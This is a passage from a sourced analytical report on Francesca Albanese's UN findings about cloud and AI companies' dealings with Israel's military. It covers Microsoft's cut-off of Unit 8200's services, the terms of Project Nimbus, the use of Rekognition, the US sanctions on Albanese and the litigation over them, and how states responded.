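Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, saying that its terms prohibited the storage of data from mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in the Ministry of Defense. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence supporting elements of The Guardian's account, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers had read Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents without opening the customer's files. Their findings are hard to reconcile with the military's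 denial, or with any claim that a provider cannot investigate a customer without reading its data. Microsoft already held many of these records in May, when it found nothing.

The cut-off was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry and its work on Israel's cybersecurity. Smith referred to "specified" subscriptions, according to *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* (Crouse, 2025). The cut-off may also have come late. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the Guardian's questions.

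Smith thanked The Guardian, saying its sources had information Microsoft could not reach because of its promises to customers. He did not mention Albanese or her report. Microsoft's May statement had cited employees' concerns as a reason for the first review, but the company also fired workers who protested, including some who occupied Smith's office in August 2025. Staff pressure may well have mattered, and Albanese's report may have added to it, but Microsoft has publicly tied the decision only to the newspaper's allegations.

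In October 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) published a letter in which it, Amnesty International, Access Now and others urged Microsoft to avoid contributing to abuses through its remaining business with Israel. Fialkov (2026) reported that in June 2026 Microsoft ended its outside inquiry and tightened its human rights procedures and its oversight of defence contracts. The new rules include stricter checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for staff to report concerns (Adelson, 2026). The changes do not include a public account of what Unit 8200 did.

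Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the factual findings. In a press release of 7 December 2026, *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services*, Tech Justice Law (2026) and other groups were still asking for a full report, as well as an independent investigation of every Microsoft contract with the Israeli government. The same day, Yakın Doğu Haber, a Turkish news site, reported a complaint to the Dutch data protection authority. The complainants allege that Microsoft's Dutch data centre helps run an app the Israeli army uses to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank.

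Cutting off a customer can also harm other people. US prosecutors have charged Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, with taking part in the attacks of 7 October, and their evidence includes six recordings. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World reported in *EVIDENCE AT RISK* that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the case and that al-Muhtadi had asked the court to halt the authentication of the recordings. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should weigh such effects before ending a business relationship, although these effects would hardly justify keeping an archive of a whole population's calls.

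### Google, Amazon and the terms of Nimbus

Google has said for years that Nimbus is for government ministries using its commercial cloud, and that the work is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. This wording does not rule out other military work, but it is difficult to reconcile with the Washington Post's documents, in which the military asked for AI tools and Google staff tried to supply them. Amazon has said much less and generally declines to discuss its customers.

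The New York Times reported in December 2024 that lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had also warned Google, before it signed the Nimbus contract, that Israel might use the project to facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Albanese cites this article only on how Israel funds Nimbus, though it would have been more useful to her as evidence of what Google knew.

Google and Amazon appear to have given up much of their power to act on such a warning. Israel's finance ministry said in 2021 that the tender barred the companies from shutting off services or denying them to particular government bodies. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, described "stringent & unorthodox controls" in the contract. They reported in The Guardian that the companies may not suspend an Israeli agency's access even if it breaks their terms of service. The companies also agreed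 to alert Israel covertly if a foreign court secretly ordered them to hand over Israeli data. The company involved would pay Israel a sum based on the foreign country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for an order from the US, whose code is +1. Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it made companies break the law was baseless.

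If the account is right, Amazon could not easily do to Unit 8200 what Microsoft did. That would help explain why the unit reportedly chose to move its recordings to Amazon.

Albanese's section on the cloud providers cites no reply from Google or Amazon. The best-known reaction from either company came from Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, in an internal forum for the company's AI staff. Employees there were discussing her report, and the Washington Post obtained the messages in July 2025. Brin wrote that using the word genocide about Gaza was "deeply offensive to many Jewish people who have suffered actual genocides", and advised care in citing "transparently antisemitic organizations like the UN". A spokesperson said that Brin was responding to a plainly biased and misleading report. Brin did not address what Google supplies to Israel, so his remarks are not evidence for or against Albanese's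 factual claims.

### The 3.5 million photographs

In November 2026 Davies and Abraham, drawing on leaked documents and military sources, reported in The Guardian that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The department that uploaded them, known as Rolling Stone, keeps photographs of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It reportedly told Amazon about the upload and wanted the photographs for a facial recognition project using Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. The Jerusalem Post article *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* adds that early in the war the military used Rekognition to look for hostages and for people it suspected of terrorism.

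Amazon's cloud division told The Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run and did not discuss customers without their consent. It denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, saying that customers visit for routine briefings and meetings. In the answers The Jerusalem Post quotes, it did not deny that the upload took place or that the military had told it about the project. The military declined to comment on contracts or services related to its operations.

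Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool*, complains on behalf of HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, that readers never learned what Rekognition can and cannot do. Rekognition compares faces and returns a score for how alike they are. The customer supplies the pictures and decides how high a score counts as a match. The software can name a stranger only if the customer has given it named photographs to compare. But Bureau of AI, in *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, says that Rolling Stone's records include millions of identity-card photos. A customer with a collection like that can use the tool to identify much of a population.

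Bureau of AI also notes that the documents do not establish what score the military required, whether a person checked the matches, or whether Rekognition determined any particular arrest. The Lieber Institute at West Point describes whistleblowers' claims that other facial recognition tools, such as Google Photos, marked civilians at checkpoints in Gaza as wanted Hamas members, leading to wrongful arrests. Amazon knew of the general danger, since it had stopped offering Rekognition's face matching to police in 2020.

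After the story, a group of employees called Amazon Worker Intifada started petitions inside and outside the company. They want Amazon to investigate and to stop selling facial recognition to Israel, according to *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026).

### Linked to the harm, or contributing to it?

Albanese does not say which of her three grades each cloud company deserves. Her three questions give different answers for the two arrangements.

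| Question | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Google and Amazon under Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a harm connected to the service? | Yes. Microsoft's own review supports elements of the reporting | Yes for the photographs, if the leaked documents are genuine; not shown for every ministry's routine work |
| Did the company increase the risk? | Probably, if engineers helped to build a separate area for the unit | Unclear. It depends on what Amazon did after the military notified it |
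| Was that enough in itself? | No. Officers chose whom to record and what to do with the calls | No. Officers chose whose faces to search for |
| Likely grade | Contributing, until September 2025 | At least directly linked |

None of the three questions is about what the company knew, so a provider cannot answer them by saying that it cannot see its customers' work. Ignorance could help against a criminal charge, but on Albanese's reading it does not change the grade.

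A provider could better defend itself by arguing that a rival would have sold the same service. Unit 8200's reported plan to move from Microsoft to Amazon gives this argument some support. But if each company could use it, neither would ever count as adding to the risk. It makes more sense to compare what the unit could do with rented storage to what it could have done alone. By its own officers' account, its servers were too small, so renting space made surveillance on that scale possible.

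Amazon's responsibility depends on facts that would be in its support records from early 2024. If the military used a standard service and Amazon only received a notice, the company is directly linked to any harm that followed. Amazon would be contributing to that harm if its engineers had helped set up the matching, or had raised the limits on the military's account knowing whose faces were in the collection. The same reasoning applies to Google's efforts to widen the military's access to its AI, though nobody has yet tied those tools to a particular abuse.

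The Nimbus terms could also raise Google's and Amazon's level of responsibility, even without new evidence about how Israel used the cloud. Albanese counts a company directly linked to harm as a contributor if it fails to stop the harm with its leverage and continues doing business anyway. Microsoft still had the right to switch services off, and eventually did so. If Google and Amazon gave up that right in 2021, after Google's own advisers had warned it of the risk, they can hardly argue now that they have no leverage.

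## How governments and the UN responded

Israel called Albanese's report "baseless", Latin Times (2025) reported, and Israel's mission in Geneva described it as legally groundless, defamatory and an abuse of her office. These objections address the report as a whole and do not identify any error about a specific contract. Israel would have had difficulty denying all the contracts, since it had announced Project Nimbus itself and one of its colonels had praised the cloud companies at a conference.

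Israel opposed Albanese's appointment in 2022. In February 2024 it barred her from the country after she wrote that Hamas had killed its victims on 7 October "in response to Israeli oppression" and not because they were Jews. She therefore wrote the report without visiting the territory it covers. Her lack of access matters little for claims based on company filings, but more for claims about what soldiers did with the technology.

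### The debate in Geneva

Albanese presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 3 July 2025. Israel and the United States had announced in February that they would stop taking part in the Council's work. Other states commented on the report but did not vote on it, so the Council neither adopted nor rejected her findings.

Rodríguez Santillán (2025), in *HRC59*, summarised the debate for the Geneva International Centre for Justice, an NGO that supports Albanese. She left out the NGOs that attacked Albanese personally, so her account makes the debate seem less hostile than it was. Most of the states she lists welcomed the report. The Palestinian representative wanted the companies held to account and added to the UN's settlement database. Brazil agreed that private business sustains the occupation, and South Africa told companies to end their links with it at once. Mexico and Chile cited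 the Guiding Principles, and Chile also wanted a binding treaty on business in conflict zones.

The European Union was more reserved. Its delegate said the EU would not apply its trade agreement with Israel to the occupied territories, but repeated that it opposes boycotts of Israel. That position is close to the distinction the ICJ drew in 2024 between Israel and the occupied territories, and it conflicts with Albanese's demand that companies leave Israel altogether. Belgium said that it and ten other EU members had asked the European Commission to analyse what the ICJ's opinion requires of them.

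Bahrain's delegate, speaking for the Arab states, was the only speaker in this account to raise technology directly. The delegate expressed concern about Israel's exports of surveillance technology tested on Palestinians, whereas Albanese's case against the cloud companies concerns technology that Israel buys. Nobody in the account named Palantir, Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon.

### Washington's campaign against her

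Before the report came out, the US government wrote to UN Secretary-General António Guterres on 20 June 2025 to demand that he remove Albanese, whom it accused of antisemitism and support for terrorism. By then she had sent her allegations to companies, and Palantir had replied in May. The US mission to the UN renewed the demand on 1 July, according to Zeteo's *Top Economists Back Francesca Albanese's Report on the 'Economy of Genocide'* (2025). Guterres had no power to remove her, because the Human Rights Council appoints Special Rapporteurs. Michigan Public (2025) described the effort as an unsuccessful pressure campaign.

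On 9 July, six days after the Geneva debate, Secretary of State Marco Rubio imposed sanctions on Albanese. He acted under Executive Order 14203, which President Trump had signed in February 2025 against the International Criminal Court. It allows sanctions on foreigners who have "directly engaged" in an ICC effort to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute Americans, Israelis or citizens of certain other allies without their country's consent.

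Rubio (2025), in *Sanctioning Lawfare that Targets U.S. and Israeli Persons*, gave three kinds of reason:

- **The ICC.** Albanese had recommended arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant. Rubio called her work with the court an infringement of sovereignty, since neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. The ICC claims jurisdiction because Palestine joined in 2015, which in its view covers crimes on Palestinian territory whatever the suspect's nationality.
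- **The companies.** She had written "threatening letters" to dozens of entities, including major American firms in technology, finance and defence. Rubio said she made "extreme and unfounded accusations" and recommended that the ICC pursue the companies and their executives. He did not say which accusations were unfounded.
- **Her views.** Rubio accused her of antisemitism, support for terrorism and contempt for the West.

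The executive order covers only the first reason and the part of the second that concerns the ICC. It does not authorise sanctions for antisemitism or for writing an accusatory letter to a company.

The report was not essential to the legal case for sanctions either. In August 2024 Albanese signed a brief to the ICC supporting the warrants. In a statement attached to the D.C. Circuit's *Cali v. Trump* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that of all her writings, this brief engaged most directly with the ICC's efforts. But Rubio sanctioned her eleven months after the brief and days after she presented the report, and he complained at length about her letters to companies. The report and those letters very probably influenced the timing, even though the US government already wanted her removed.

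Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, welcomed the sanctions as "a clear message" to the UN, Fox News reported. A spokesman for Guterres called them a dangerous precedent. Margaret Satterthwaite, the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, objected to treating human rights work as akin to terrorism. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty International's secretary general, said in the organisation's *USA* (2025) that Special Rapporteurs "are not appointed to please governments".

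### Life under sanctions

No American person or company may give Albanese money, goods or services, or do business for her benefit, without a licence. Violators risk fines and criminal penalties. The ban applies to email and cloud providers as well as banks, so the American technology companies she accused may not serve her as a customer. The order also bars her and her immediate family from the United States, which keeps her away from UN headquarters in New York.

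The effects reach beyond America. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reproduces an opinion in which Judge Richard Leon set out the family's evidence of them. Albanese lost access to a joint American bank account, and several European banks refused to open one for her. Her husband's health insurer stopped paying her medical costs, and Georgetown and Columbia universities cut their ties with her. Her husband, Massimiliano Cali, an economist at the World Bank, cannot travel to its headquarters and lost positions there.

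Albanese's daughter is a US citizen, so in principle she could break the law by buying her mother something. In August 2025 the US Treasury issued a licence for ordinary dealings between parent and child. A second licence allows the family to maintain or sell its Washington flat, but the proceeds of a sale would go into a blocked account.

The UN criticised the sanctions but did not contest them in court. In January 2026 it told Albanese that it was "not in a position to authorize" her to sue. Her husband and daughter sued instead, on 25 February, according to Clearinghouse's *L.C. v. Trump* (2026).

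On 13 May Leon ordered the government to stop enforcing the sanctions while the case continued. He held that the sanctions probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Foreigners abroad do not generally have rights under the US Constitution, but Leon found that Albanese had "substantial connections" to the US. She lived there from 2012 to 2015, owns a home there, has an American daughter and used to travel there for work.

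Firmin (2026) wrote in *Trump Administration Weaponises Sanctions Against Human Rights* that the US government took Albanese off the sanctions list, then restored her on 27 May. In between, on 22 May, the D.C. Circuit temporarily suspended most of Leon's order. On 15 June it extended the suspension until it decides the government's appeal, on condition that the government respects the two family licences.

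Katsas, joined by one of the other two judges hearing the request, argued that connections of this kind protect foreigners only while they are inside the United States. The sanctions punished what Albanese had said abroad, so in his view the First Amendment did not apply. Both judges therefore thought her family would probably lose on that claim. But Ben-David (2026) pointed out in *Francesca Albanese loses legal bid to maintain suspension of US sanctions* that the court has not ruled on whether the sanctions are lawful.

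The June order was the latest known ruling in her case as of early December 2026. Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* that a judge in a different case held in November that the ICC sanctions violate the First Amendment, and extended protection to all Americans, while earlier rulings had covered only the people who sued. That could help Americans who want to work with people under sanctions, but it does not settle whether Albanese, an Italian living in Tunisia, has free speech rights of her own.

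### Her impartiality

Critics of Albanese often cite a 2014 Facebook post in which she wrote that a "Jewish lobby" had subjugated the United States. She has expressed regret for the phrase, saying she meant the lobbying group AIPAC, and denies being antisemitic. She says she criticizes Israel for its conduct and its violations of international law.

The dispute resumed in February 2026, when Albanese spoke of a "common enemy of humanity" at a forum in Doha. Ben-David reports that she was referring to Israel, and that Britain joined France and Germany in voicing concern about her conduct. Albanese says she meant the system that had enabled genocide. A panel of UN human rights experts found that ministers had relied on a doctored video of the speech.

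None of this affects whether Microsoft sold cloud storage to Israel's military, which the company confirms. Her impartiality matters more where readers have to trust her judgement, as with the confidential submissions and her choice of what to leave out. She left out key parts of Palantir's and Microsoft's defences, which is a better reason to be cautious about the report than an old Facebook post.

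### The economists' letter

Yanis Varoufakis, Thomas Piketty, Nassim Nicholas Taleb and others defended Albanese in an open letter that Zeteo published on 7 July 2025. They called the report a major contribution to understanding the economics of the occupation and urged the UN to reject the demand for her dismissal.

Their passage on technology is less careful than Albanese's. They write that Palantir's algorithms have "most likely been crucial" in selecting targets across Gaza. She does not go that far, and they give no evidence for the claim. They also say that companies are testing "automated execution systems" on Palestinians. In the published accounts of Lavender and Gospel, officers still approved the targets, however hastily, which is a different accusation, though also a grave one.

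The economists also write, without giving dates, that Israel's defence budget doubled, whereas Albanese reports a smaller rise. The letter shows that prominent economists found her thesis persuasive, but it does not independently support her factual claims, because they took their material from the report.

### What states agreed in Bogotá

Two weeks after the Geneva debate, on 15 and 16 July 2025, 32 states met in Bogotá at the invitation of the Hague Group, which nine countries had founded that January to uphold the rulings of the ICJ and the ICC on the conflict. Twelve states agreed to six measures. Five of these states were from Latin America and the Caribbean (Colombia, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines), four from Asia (Indonesia, Malaysia, Iraq and Oman) and three from Africa (South Africa, Namibia and Libya). Turkey joined them later that month.

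| Measure | Could it affect cloud and AI companies? |
|---|---|
| Stop arms, fuel, military equipment and dual-use technology from going to Israel | Yes, if a state counts rented computing as dual-use technology |
| Close ports to ships at high risk of carrying these goods | Only for hardware, such as servers |
| Stop ships under their own flags from carrying them | Only for hardware |
| Review public contracts so that public money and institutions do not support the occupation | Yes, including the government's own purchases |
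| Investigate and prosecute international crimes | In principle, through cases against executives |
| Support universal jurisdiction, which lets national courts try grave crimes committed abroad | In principle, in the same way |

The review of public contracts is the measure most likely to affect the four companies. A ministry in Malaysia or Colombia that buys Microsoft software would have to check whether its money supports a supplier of the occupation. Under Albanese's test, it would probably have to look for another supplier. An export ban by the twelve countries would affect the companies much less, because Israel does not get its cloud services from those countries. Neither the United States, where all four companies are based, nor the Netherlands, where Microsoft stored Unit 8200's recordings, attended the conference.

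Albanese went to Bogotá and called for action, and the measures resemble several of her recommendations. Her earlier report may have encouraged them, but there is no good evidence that it caused them. The Hague Group had already been formed to enforce the courts' rulings, and demands for an arms embargo were much older than her report. Israel's mission to the UN called the meeting a "moral travesty", and the US State Department accused the group of turning international law into a weapon against the West.

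Some European governments went further on their own. Slovenia announced an arms embargo on 31 July, and Spain's parliament approved one in October. Both had sent representatives to Bogotá without joining the twelve states. Ireland's government had introduced its bill to ban trade with the settlements in June, before the report appeared.

### The settlement database and the courts

OHCHR expanded its settlement database from 97 companies to 158 in September 2025. Palantir, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon were not on it. Their absence does not clear them of Albanese's accusations, because the database covers only specified activities connected with settlements. It would not list a company for storing phone calls from Gaza or supplying software to an army headquarters. OHCHR had also not assessed every business reported to it. Albanese's report came before this update but did not lead to the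 database, which the Human Rights Council ordered in 2016.

By December 2026, no prosecutor was publicly known to have charged any of the four companies or their executives on the basis of the report. Microsoft's service cut-off came after the report, but the company linked it to The Guardian's reporting.

The report's clearest use in court has been against Albanese, when US government lawyers quoted its call for prosecutions to defend the sanctions on her. According to Leon's summary of their filing, they singled out American firms including Lockheed Martin, Caterpillar and Chevron, none of which is in the report's technology section.

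Albanese also faces a lawsuit from Christian Friends of Israeli Communities, a US charity. The suit is probably connected to her report, since the report names the charity as a source of money for settlement projects. According to Clearinghouse, the pro-Israel group UN Watch attached the charity's complaint to its own brief in the sanctions case.

### Her later reports

In October 2025 Albanese published *Gaza Genocide: a collective crime*, which turns from companies to the governments that arm, trade with and protect Israel. According to *Summary of the UN Special Rapporteur's Report on Gaza Genocide*, by Midani, Florijancic and Willberg, she now argues that because Israel refuses to separate itself from the occupied territory, other states must presume the two cannot be separated and must boycott Israel as a whole. The summary mentions none of the four technology companies, but the argument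 affects them all.

This gives a reason for a premise that Albanese had mostly asserted in the earlier report. The premise is still a presumption, which a company could try to rebut by showing that a particular service has nothing to do with the occupation. She also counts 38 per cent of the EU's 2024 trade with Israel as dual-use, so the embargo she wants on dual-use goods would stop a large part of ordinary commerce.

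In her July 2026 report, *Truth under the rubble*, Albanese (2026) argues that influential news organisations and digital platforms pushed Palestinian voices aside and repeated Israeli narratives, which helped to legitimise atrocities. She drew on 89 submissions and asked 12 media organisations for comment, three of which replied. The accusation against platforms concerns what their users can see and say, so it widens her criticism of technology companies but adds no evidence about the cloud contracts or Palantir's software.
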